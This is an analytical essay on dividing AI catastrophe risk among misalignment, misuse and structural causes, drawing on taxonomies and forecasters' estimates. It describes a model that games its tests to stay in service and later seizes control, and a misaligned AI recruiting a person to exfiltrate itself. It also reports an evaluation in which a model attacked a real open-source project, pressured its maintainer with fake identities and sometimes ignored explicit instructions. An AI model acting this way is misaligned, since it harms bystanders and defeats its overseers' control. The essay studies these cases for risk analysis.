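# Dividing total AI risk among misalignment, misuse and structural causes

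## What a share of AI risk means

Many researchers think artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity, and some have estimated the probability. Their estimates vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

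People who offer such a number often divide it as well. A typical remark is "Half of my AI risk is misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. The other half is then usually split between misuse and structural causes. Misuse is when a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause serious harm or seize power illegitimately. Structural causes are conditions, such as competition, incentives or weak institutions, that make harm likely without any one actor intending it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use nearly the same three categories, with "systemic" for the third, and warn that most real risks will combine them.

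Some forecasters are gloomier than others about everything. A commenter on the forum post *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai* pointed out that this makes absolute estimates hard to compare between people, but affects relative estimates, such as shares, less. Two people can still only compare shares if they mean the same thing by "share", and the remark about misalignment can be read in three ways.

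### Three readings of one sentence

The speaker may be assigning each possible catastrophe to exactly one cause, with half of the total probability going to misalignment. Death statistics work this way. In the main tables of *Global, regional, and national life expectancy, all-cause mortality, and cause-specific mortality*, a report of the Global Burden of Disease Study, each death has exactly one underlying cause, the one that began the series of events leading to it. When Kauk put the survey question to 241 AI language models, each similarly had to choose exactly one primary cause from four, although the prompt included the statement that "these causes can interact".

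Loss of control over AI was the cause given in 88% of the models' answers. That figure doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from loss of control, because a respondent who attributes 40% of the risk to it and 20% to each of the other causes gives the same answer as one who attributes 95% to it.

The speaker may instead mean each cause's contribution. If a catastrophe grew out of a misaligned system and a reckless race between companies, part of it belongs to each, and the speaker adds up the parts. Most people may well mean this, but it is the hardest reading to make precise, because the events do not determine how large each part is. Epidemiologists face the same problem. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, apportion a disease among several exposures so that the shares total exactly 100%, by giving the cases that needed two exposures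 their own category. Their model does not determine how to divide that category between the two exposures.

In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) agrees with Kempthorne's 1978 argument that partitioning causation is meaningless when several factors act together. This is a good reason not to look for each factor's share in the data. A forecaster can still choose a rule for dividing cases with joint causes, as long as the audience knows which rule was used.

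The third reading concerns prevention: if misalignment went away and everything else ran its course, half of the risk would go with it. The fall in risk is the removal effect of the cause. As a share it is

(total risk − risk without the cause) ÷ total risk,

which has the same form as the "population attributable fraction" that Levine discusses.

Sorting deaths by cause can give very different shares from working out how many deaths removing each cause would prevent. Lee and Wu traced 19.7% of oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the two together and 34.7% to neither. Ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths, because it would prevent the joint cases as well as those due to betel alone. By the same reasoning, ending smoking would prevent 46.8%. With the 34.7% traced to neither habit, these shares add up to 127.1%.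 The joint deaths are counted twice because either change would have prevented them. Levine notes that shares calculated for one cause at a time will usually sum to more than 100%.

Sorting risk by cause also doesn't by itself show how much risk would disappear if one cause were removed. Woodward (2019), in *Causal Attribution, Counterfactuals and Disease Interventions*, argued that attributing deaths to diseases predicts what would happen if a disease vanished only under strong assumptions of independence, which are unlikely to hold in many realistic circumstances.

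Discussions of AI risk slide between the readings all the time. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, published an exchange about two sorts of AI system, those that consistently have large unintended goals and those that have them only very rarely. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the participants, replied that the consistently misaligned systems are "most of the risk", and then added that rare misalignment is "a significant multiplier" on the chance of ending up in that kind of bad world. The first half of the answer sorts. The second half is about removal: if rare misalignment doubled the risk, its absence would cut the risk in half. (Cotton-Barratt guessed that the multiplier is below two, without much confidence.)

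The same slide can make people seem to disagree when they don't. The forum post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. It finds races and cut corners even in the stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of misaligned AI. Someone who insists that the large majority is misalignment may still agree with the post about every catastrophe, if both are talking about removal effects.

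### Which outcome, by when, and on what condition

Forecasters who assign shares of AI risk are dividing up the probability of an outcome. That outcome needs a definition and a date, but forecasters often leave it vague.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Two months earlier, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment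 science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

The two figures look alike but describe different outcomes, since people might survive a takeover, and they cover different periods, a decade and a year. The choice of outcome and time horizon also affects the share assigned to each cause. Misalignment plays a part in nearly every takeover, almost by definition, as Christiano uses the term, whereas extinction could also result from a disease that people made on purpose with the help of an obedient machine. A transfer of decisions to machines over several decades can hardly contribute to next year's risk, though it may contribute a good deal by 2100. The survey question that Kauk reused has no date.

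In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three final outcomes, which can overlap: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no realistic way to regain influence over the future. Grey and Segerie use the broader term "catastrophe" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and reserve "existential" for harms that don't allow recovery.

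Severity matters because dividing a total into shares treats all the cases in it as equally bad. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Total existential risk* states this assumption explicitly, saying that risks can be compared by their contribution to the total if they differ in probability but not in severity. Franzen worries less about extinction than about people who use AI to oppress and kill others. This ranking is coherent, but it does not divide one total because the harms in it differ in size.

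Many forecasts are also conditional. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another occurs. Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions. This differs from his overall estimate, which allows for the chance that they slow down. The probability that two events both occur is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Christiano also saw perhaps a one in three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, arrives within a year if nobody slows down. If a forecaster accepts the one in three figure and puts the chance of a takeover once such a system exists at 30% (a value chosen only for the arithmetic), the probability of a takeover by that route is one third of 30%, or 10%. Sienicki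 and Sienicki use the same rule and note that it does not require the two events to be independent.

### From probabilities to shares

Total risk is the probability that a given outcome will happen by a given date from any AI-related cause. A share is the percentage of that total due to one cause. If total risk is 20% and misalignment accounts for 5 percentage points of it, misalignment's share is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. It is easy to confuse this share with the 5% probability, and doing so can hide large disagreements between forecasters. If two forecasters both attribute half of total risk to misalignment, but one puts the total at 2% and the other at 40%, the first puts the risk from misalignment at 1% and the second at 20%.

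When a speaker sorts catastrophes by cause, misalignment's share is the conditional probability that a catastrophe, if one happens, is due to misalignment. This differs from the probability that misalignment, if it occurs, leads to a catastrophe. Misaligned systems might be common and mostly harmless, yet still cause most catastrophes.

The probability that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their probabilities only if the events are mutually exclusive, meaning that they cannot both happen. Otherwise, one has to subtract the probability that both happen. For example, if there is a 12% chance of a catastrophe in which misalignment plays a part, a 10% chance of one in which a structural cause plays a part, and a 6% chance of one in which both do, then the chance of a catastrophe involving at least one of the two is 12 + 10 − 6, or 16%, rather than 22%.

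The remedy is to divide the possibilities so that each falls into exactly one group, even if the groups share causes. Sienicki and Sienicki split existential outcomes into those that involve a sudden civilisation-wide catastrophe and those that do not. The probabilities of the two groups add up to the total existential risk, even though the same pressures may contribute to both.

### A hundred catastrophic futures

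This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 equally likely futures. In 100 of them, AI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100, so total risk is 10%. Each of those 100 futures belongs to one group, based on the causes it needed. A future "needed" a cause if the catastrophe would not have happened without it. Other causes may have been present without making a difference.

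| Causes that the catastrophe needed | Futures | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment alone | 20 | 2% |
| Misuse alone | 10 | 1% |
| Structural causes alone | 10 | 1% |
| Misalignment and structural causes | 40 | 4% |
| Misuse and structural causes | 15 | 1.5% |
| Misalignment and misuse | 5 | 0.5% |
| All catastrophic futures | 100 | 10% |

The groups are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to the total. The example includes no futures that needed all three causes, which keeps the arithmetic short. One story for each group illustrates the pathways, the sequences of events that lead from AI development to the outcome.

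In one future where misalignment alone causes a catastrophe, a company is years ahead of its rivals and takes its time, and nobody intends any harm. The company's new system passes every test because it has learned that good behaviour keeps it in service, but its actual goal differs from the one its developers meant to give it. The company lets it run data centres and later much of the electricity grid, and the system eventually shuts people out permanently.

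In a case of misuse alone, a sect that wants humanity to disappear poses as a vaccine institute and gains access to an AI system that does exactly what its users ask. The members use it to design several diseases, which they release over a period of years until even remote populations have died out. The remote populations matter because Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an extinction scenario needs a reason why scattered survivors would not survive in the long run. Better alignment would not have helped. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligned AI with general abilities itself creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

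In a scenario with only structural causes, companies, courts and ministries hand over one decision after another to AI systems because the systems are cheaper and usually right, and because whoever refuses falls behind. The systems do what their owners want. Each step is sensible on its own, a possibility that Sienicki and Sienicki also describe, but after fifty years no remaining institution could take the decisions back.

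The largest group needed both misalignment and structural causes. For example, engineers at one of two racing companies find signs that their new model is hiding its aims, and they ask for six months to repair it. The rival is a month from release, so the managers go ahead, and the model takes over. Six months would have been enough to repair the model, and rushing the release of a well-aligned model would have done no damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics partly as a race for advantage that raises the risk that developers release unsafe systems.

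In the futures where the disaster needed both misuse and structural causes, a company under pressure to ship puts off work on its security. A terrorist group steals the company's model, removes its safeguards and uses it to make the diseases described in the earlier story. Good security would have kept the group out, and without the group, nobody would have died because of the weak security. The weak security, at least, has a real counterpart today. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's statement that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms.

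The rarest combination is misalignment and misuse. Grey and Segerie mention that it could arise when someone corrupts a system's training. For example, an employee might secretly alter a model's training so that it will rob banks for him. If the tampering goes wrong, the model could end up with goals that neither he nor the company wanted, and seize control. This catastrophe requires both misuse and misalignment, because the model would have been safe if he had not tampered with it, and the world would have recovered from the enormous theft if the model had obeyed him.

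The three readings differ in how they count the 60 futures, out of 100, that needed two causes. Of these, 40 needed both misalignment and a structural cause. A forecaster who sorts has to put each of the 40 under one label. One who measures contribution splits each between the two causes, and one who asks about removal counts all 40 in full under both. The three will report different shares for misalignment even though they agree on all 100 futures.

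## What separates misalignment, misuse and structural causes

The hundred-futures example specifies which causes each catastrophe needed. Forecasters don't have that information about real events, and researchers use different principles to classify them.

Some people classify AI harms by who, if anyone, intended them, others by which person or machine acted last before the damage, and others by what made the damage likely. The choice often makes little difference. If a sect uses an obedient AI system to design diseases, the sect both intended the deaths and took the last step. The case is harder if an employee secretly alters a model's training so that it will rob banks for him, and the model then causes a different harm. The employee intended harm but not that harm, the model acted last, and the company made something of the kind likely by letting one employee alter a training run unseen.

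"Misalignment" and "misuse" both describe an agent, which is a machine in the first case and a person in the second. "Structural cause" describes the conditions in which agents act. A catastrophe can therefore have both a responsible agent and a structural cause, just as a forest fire can result from both an arsonist and a dry summer.

### How structure joined accident and misuse

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* in 2019, most people in the field divided AI risk into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. Accidents meant harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. The accident category is broader than misalignment because it includes failures like this one, where the system doesn't have a wrong goal.

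Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories tend to pick out only the last step in a causal chain. Policy then concentrates on that step, for example by punishing culprits or restricting obviously dangerous technology. Their counterexample is the railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, so whatever they contributed fits neither category.

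To fill the gap, the two proposed a structural perspective and a test of whether changing one agent's behaviour could significantly reduce the chance of harm. With accidents and misuse it could, for example if a malicious person lost access or an engineer took more care. From the structural perspective, many situations would stay about as risky even if one agent behaved differently. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

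AI and its surroundings influence each other. AI might help states track missiles and submarines that their rivals had thought safe. Those rivals would then have reason to strike early in a crisis, so AI would have raised the risk of a nuclear war in which no AI system took part. Existing pressures also shape how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

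The Uber case fits the test badly, because a single decision to leave the brake enabled would have prevented the crash. It is structural only in the looser sense that career and market pressures made that decision less likely. The 2019 article therefore contains two ideas of structure. On the strict one, a harm is structural if no single agent could have done much about it, and such harms form a separate category. Structure in the looser sense is whatever pushed the agents toward a dangerous choice, and it can contribute to any accident or misuse.

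Sam Clarke and Whittlestone mostly take the loose view in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They argue that if any risk can be looked at through a structural lens, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. One can still ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it. The second question is about removal effects, and it does have an answer.

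They do identify two groups of risks in which structure is especially visible. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash or the misuse of a model that spread because of publication incentives. The second is risks that hardly look like AI risks, such as the nuclear example. Both groups can include accidents and misuse, but each also contains some cases that are neither, such as a gradual handover of control to AI systems under competitive pressure.

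### Krueger's objection and Shah's reply

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (January 2023), the AI researcher David Krueger expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation prevents it. He thinks this happens by default with any technology that can do heavy harm to outsiders. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did, while calling it misuse suggests that they intended to do evil. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

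Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's taxonomy, replied that the words have nearly the opposite effect on him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounds much more as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point and that there was a rhetorical case against "structural". He still thought the word often described reality better, because talk of accidents leads people to think that developers only need to be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing them toward less caution.

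Shah is right that a structural explanation can excuse people, and Krueger is right that an individual explanation can leave the incentives unchanged. Both points are about how listeners react, and neither helps identify what caused a given catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, complained in the same discussion that he could not tell how much of the argument was about connotations and how much was about what is likely to happen. He also defended a version of the old distinction, arguing that if an AI system kills everyone, the people who switched it on either wanted that or didn't, and that newcomers keep assuming warnings about AI refer to people who want it. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident.

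That answer shows a gap in the two-way split. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post filled it with a scale from the law: intent (a person means to cause the harm), oblique intent (they know it will follow as a side effect), recklessness (they know it might happen), negligence (they miss a risk they should have seen) and accident (they could not have foreseen it). "Accident versus misuse" names the two ends of this scale, but most of Krueger's scenarios fall in between.

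The scale grades people by what they knew and wanted, so it can't measure how much competition contributed. Two equally reckless managers may have been under very different competitive pressure. In a later reply to a comment on the post, Clarke doubted whether anyone can sort cases by their larger cause. Clarke wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a case structural if it was mostly due to incentives and misuse if it was mostly due to malice, but Clarke found it "pretty unclear" what "mostly" means. This doubt seems well founded, because if a catastrophe needed both a thief and a badly guarded model, neither was more necessary than the other.

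### Later taxonomies

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use and rogue AIs correspond closely to misuse and misalignment. The other two are structural. A race is competitive pressure between companies or countries, while organisational risks arise inside one of them, for example from a poor safety culture. This distinction is useful because a laboratory can repair its own safety culture but can't end a race alone.

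*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from highly capable AI and distinguishes four areas of risk. Dafoe, who helped introduce the structural perspective six years earlier, is a co-author.

- Misuse: a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
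- Misalignment: an AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: an AI system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that it would.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

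The old category of accidents now has two parts, misalignment and mistakes, which differ in what the AI knows. An AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance has made a mistake. An agent that gives its overseers persuasive answers it knows are false is misaligned. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to cover cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias, and even cases where training has led a model to believe honestly that some harmful action is good.

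The definition of structural risk, meanwhile, has become strict. Shah and colleagues' version is close to the one-agent test of 2019 and would exclude the Uber crash. They chose their four areas because each calls for different countermeasures, not to divide total risk into percentages, and they warn that the areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from earlier frameworks, comes closer to what a forecaster needs for sorting. It has seven subject domains, and its coders put each risk in the single most relevant one. Misuse by malicious actors has a domain, and so do the failures of AI systems themselves. Competitive dynamics falls under socioeconomic and environmental harms. With only one domain per risk, a coder who files a rushed, misaligned model under system failures records nothing about the rush. (The Repository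 separately records whether a human or an AI caused each risk, and whether on purpose, which recovers some of the lost information about intent.)

### Four hard cases

Suppose again that a company released a suspect model when a rival was close, but that nobody knows whether its managers would have waited without the rival. Nobody there wanted a takeover, and the model acted last, so misalignment was certainly a cause. The managers were reckless, but they did not misuse the model, since they never directed it to do harm. There was also a structural cause only if they would have waited without the rival. Even a full record of their meetings might not settle this, because people who have made a dangerous choice have good reason to say that a competitor forced it on them.

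In the next case, an executive has a few trusted engineers train the company's system to serve him personally and to hide the fact. The system later helps him seize power. This is misuse if cases are classified by who intended harm. Whether it is also misalignment depends on whose intentions count. The system does what the executive wants, and he is in some sense one of its developers, but it acts against the wishes of the company, most of its engineers and all of its ordinary users. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, a system that knowingly acts against the company's intent is misaligned. But if the executive's wishes count as the developer's intent, the seizure of power is neither misalignment nor misuse, because both require acting against the developer's intent. The definition of misuse in the section "What a share of AI risk means" avoids this gap because it doesn't mention developers.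 A workable convention is to treat a system that obeys the plotter as his tool and count the case as misuse alone.

Under the convention, the classification changes if the plot fails. In the discussion under *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rob Bensinger considered someone who tries to become dictator but can't align the AI system meant to help. Bensinger would call this an accident, because it doesn't matter what people wanted to do with an AI system if they are completely unable to make it do that. This describes the outcome persuasively, but it accounts for what the catastrophe needed only if somebody else would have built the same system anyway. If the system existed only because of the would-be dictator's ambition, the ambition was necessary too, and the case belongs under both misuse and misalignment, like the bank robber's model.

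In the third case, from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company's control. They call this a combination of misuse and misalignment, although in misuse the human usually directs the AI. A rule based on the last actor might well blame the malicious person, who carries out the final step. That seems wrong if the system could just as easily have hired an honest courier and lied about what was in the parcel. The person's malice is a cause only if the plan needed someone willing to do harm.

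In the last case, the owners of several large companies have AI systems that do exactly what they ask. The owners accept that machines will replace humanity, and they instruct their systems accordingly. If replacement is their aim, this is misuse on an enormous scale. If they would prefer people to survive but accept the loss as a consequence of doing business, they know about the harm without seeking it, which is oblique intent. Whether "deliberately uses AI to cause serious harm" covers oblique intent is a matter of choice. If each owner goes along only because the others would otherwise take over the market, the case comes closer to a purely structural one.

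Byrnes described a military version in which two countries each ask their AI systems to win a war, and the systems together kill everyone. He would not necessarily call either side a bad actor, and the systems pursued the goals they were given. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended that outcome, and suggested that intentions are best thought of as incomplete specifications. If that is right, it is also sometimes unclear whether a system is obedient or misaligned, because no instruction covers everything the person giving it would object to.

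### A model attacks a real project

The definitions are easier to apply to invented cases, because the inventor knows everyone's motives. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows how well the definitions work when nobody knows everyone's motives.

In July 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in ten of which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer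 refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

Under the two-way division of 2019, this was an accident, because the testers wanted the model to attack only a simulated target and it behaved in a way they had not intended. Google DeepMind's definitions also require deciding whether the model was misaligned or made a mistake. During the test, it referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If it thought they were fictional, it did not know it was attacking real people.

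In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation at the institute. During a long task, the model continues from a summary of earlier work. The researchers took this summary at the point just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet, so its actions had no real effects. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

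With about four additions on average, the model began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every observed sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid kinds of justification, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task.

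This makes an innocent mistake unlikely, though it does not show that the model knew what it was doing in the way a person would. Whatever produces a model's answer to a direct question may not affect what it does deep in a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have carried over less well to long tasks than to questions, but they leave the matter open. Six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. Only three showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

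Under the very broad sense of "know" that Shah and colleagues use, motivated reasoning probably counts as knowledge, which would make the event misalignment. Their definition of a mistake also fits a sustained campaign badly, because it requires a short sequence of outputs. The event is also misalignment under UK AISI's own definition, which doesn't mention knowledge. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

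If misalignment means pursuing unintended ends, even this event qualifies only if the intended end was to solve the challenge without attacking bystanders. The model was trying to solve the challenge, as the testers had asked. The institute had not specifically told the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. But everyone involved surely meant the challenge to be solved without attacking bystanders, and a definition that ignored this would exclude any system that does terrible things to finish its assigned work.

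The test setup also contributed. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and had turned off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. The institute had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and by its own account did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. One could reasonably classify the event under organisational risks rather than rogue AIs in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues.

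By the strict test, the event was not structural, because one institute could have prevented it by turning off the internet connection. The looser sense fits better, since such configurations were common among evaluators. *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database links the event to an August 2026 report that a Meta model had exploited a weakness in a real outside service during a similar evaluation. Anthropic has described other incidents in which a misconfiguration connected its model Claude to the open internet after Claude had been told it was in a simulation without access. A false belief excuses a model's behavior more if it came from the instructions than if the model reached it by bad inference, so those incidents start out closer to mistakes.

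A coder for the MIT repository who could choose only one domain would most likely choose the failures of AI systems, and the record would then omit the internet access, the faulty prompts and the outdated judgement. The AI Incident Database avoids this choice by listing separately who developed the systems, who deployed them and who was allegedly harmed.

### Structure as a second question

Some of these boundaries are reliable, because it is usually clear whether anyone wanted the catastrophe and whether an AI system obeyed the person directing it. The sect with its diseases and the company whose model shuts people out of power differ in both respects, whichever taxonomy one uses.

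Other boundaries depend on conventions that a forecaster has to choose and state, such as whose intentions a system must serve to count as aligned, and whether a harm that someone foresaw but did not seek is misuse. The line between mistakes and misalignment depends on what "know" means, and the July test shows that researchers can study a model for months without finding a fact that settles where the line falls.

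Structural causes are usually conditions that contribute to misalignment or misuse, rather than alternatives to them. They form a separate category only when no AI system departed from its intended behavior and nobody meant harm, as when people gradually hand decisions over to machines. The hundred-futures example is therefore easier to read as answers to two separate questions, one about the agents involved and one about the conditions they acted in.

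| What went wrong with an agent | No structural cause needed | Structural cause needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 20 | 40 |
| Misuse | 10 | 15 |
| Misalignment and misuse | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 |
| All catastrophic futures | 35 | 65 |

Pure mistakes would go in the "Neither" row, which is zero because the example has none. Shah and colleagues also expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

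On the loose view, structure plays a part in 65 of the 100 futures, which would support Krueger's claim about a large majority. On the strict view, only the 10 in the "Neither" row are certain to count. Each of the other 55 counts only if changing one agent would not have prevented the catastrophe. For example, if the racing company had repaired its model, the rival a month behind might have released one just as dangerous, which would make the catastrophe structural even on the strict view. Two forecasters who agree on every number in the table could therefore report a structural share anywhere from 10% to 65%.

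## How individual forecasters have split their risk

Few forecasters have published separate probabilities for several pathways, and none of the splits below uses exactly the categories of misalignment, misuse and structural causes. Most of these forecasters give one number for AI systems that take over or kill people, and one or two more for everything else.

The newest split is from *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander (2026) starts from a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't wipe out humanity, he sees an "additional 30% chance" of some other permanent loss of human potential. This second group includes AI systems that are only partly misaligned,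 systems that obey a regime with abhorrent values, and a bioweapon or nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Alexander sets no deadline, but in the scenario he finds most likely, the point of no return comes around 2040.

### Two uses of "additional"

Alexander's 30% applies only if the first danger passes. The chance of that is 80%, assuming that an AI past the point of no return gets what it wants. The 30% therefore adds 24 percentage points to the first danger's 20%, for a total of 44%, and AI that wants to eliminate humanity accounts for 45% of that total. Simply adding 20% and 30% gives a total of 50% and lowers that share to 40%.

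Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used "additional" differently in 2024. He gave about a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of its first AGI systems and dies out as a result. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can do.) He gave an additional 50% to a slower process, in which people hand the economy over to machines, industry by industry, until it no longer keeps humans alive. His stated total is 85% by 2050, so the 50% must be percentage points of the total. In Alexander's usage, the 50% would apply to the remaining 65% and add only 32.5 points. Critch's numbers imply that if loss of control doesn't kill everyone, gradual replacement still has a 77% chance of doing so (50 ÷ 65).

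The two groups could easily overlap, since an AI system that has escaped control might kill people by building an economy with no place for them. When a commenter asked how separate the two scenarios were, Critch said that he counts any extinction resulting from a loss-of-control event as loss of control, even if the industrial process is what kills people. He counts only the cases without such an event as gradual replacement. His reason is that once people have lost control they can no longer avert the extinction, so the loss of control is the main cause. He had hoped that the word "additional" would make the separation clear.

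This is a priority rule, because every case that involves loss of control is counted as loss of control, and only the rest are counted as gradual replacement. Loss of control therefore accounts for 41% of the total (35 ÷ 85) and gradual replacement for 59%. Counting the mixed cases as gradual replacement would lower the 41%, but Critch did not say how many there are.

The deadline for extinction could change the shares more than the rule does. Critch expected 28 of the 35 points for loss of control to come from events before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He placed 40 of the 50 points for gradual replacement in a process that would kill the last people between 2040 and 2050. For extinction by 2040, loss of control therefore has at least 28 points and gradual replacement at most 10, so loss of control's share is at least about 74%. In the same discussion, Critch agreed that an extinction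 complete by 2035 would most likely come from loss of control.

Loss of control, as Critch describes it, is close to misalignment. Gradual replacement resembles the previous section's example of company owners whose obedient systems replace humanity. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept the replacement and gain power as it proceeds. Gradual replacement is a structural risk to the extent that competition drives it, and misuse to the extent that those people want the result. Critch's 50% estimate doesn't separate the two.

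### Haste inside the misalignment number

Structural causes can also contribute to the categories that sound like misalignment. Critch thought the main way to reduce the 35% was regulation, in particular a ban on fully automated AI research that nobody controls. If regulation could prevent those extinctions, many of them would presumably require both weak regulation and an uncontrollable system.

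Alexander gives numbers for a similar effect. He would put the chance of hostile AI at 50% instead of 20% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage. He also thinks "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, would be 20 percentage points lower if a company gave a very good alignment team plenty of computing power and years to work than if it rushed a mediocre team and treated it as an afterthought. That difference is as large as his headline figure. Many of the futures behind his 20% may therefore have needed both misalignment and a rush, like the largest group in the hundred-futures example, but he classifies all of them as cases of AI that wants to eliminate humanity.

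That headline figure of 20% leaves out the 24 points for everything else, so Alexander's stated p(doom) is less than half of the total that his own split implies. He also says that the 20% is rounded. A 40% chance of an international pause on AI development should lower it to about 12%, but he thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and that a pause would mostly delay the danger. He suspects that his real estimate is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it once he allows for one. If "a few" means three and the 30% stays the same, the share of hostile AI ranges from 41% to 50%, so the rounding affects the share more than the choice between the two readings of "additional" does.

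### One forecaster, two outcomes

Paul Christiano divided the risk of two outcomes in a 2023 post, and the shares differed between them. One outcome was an AI takeover, which he defined as a world governed by AI systems that humans had failed to give human values or much concern for helping people. He put its probability at 22%, with 15 points for takeovers by systems that humans build and 7 for cases where those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover happens later.

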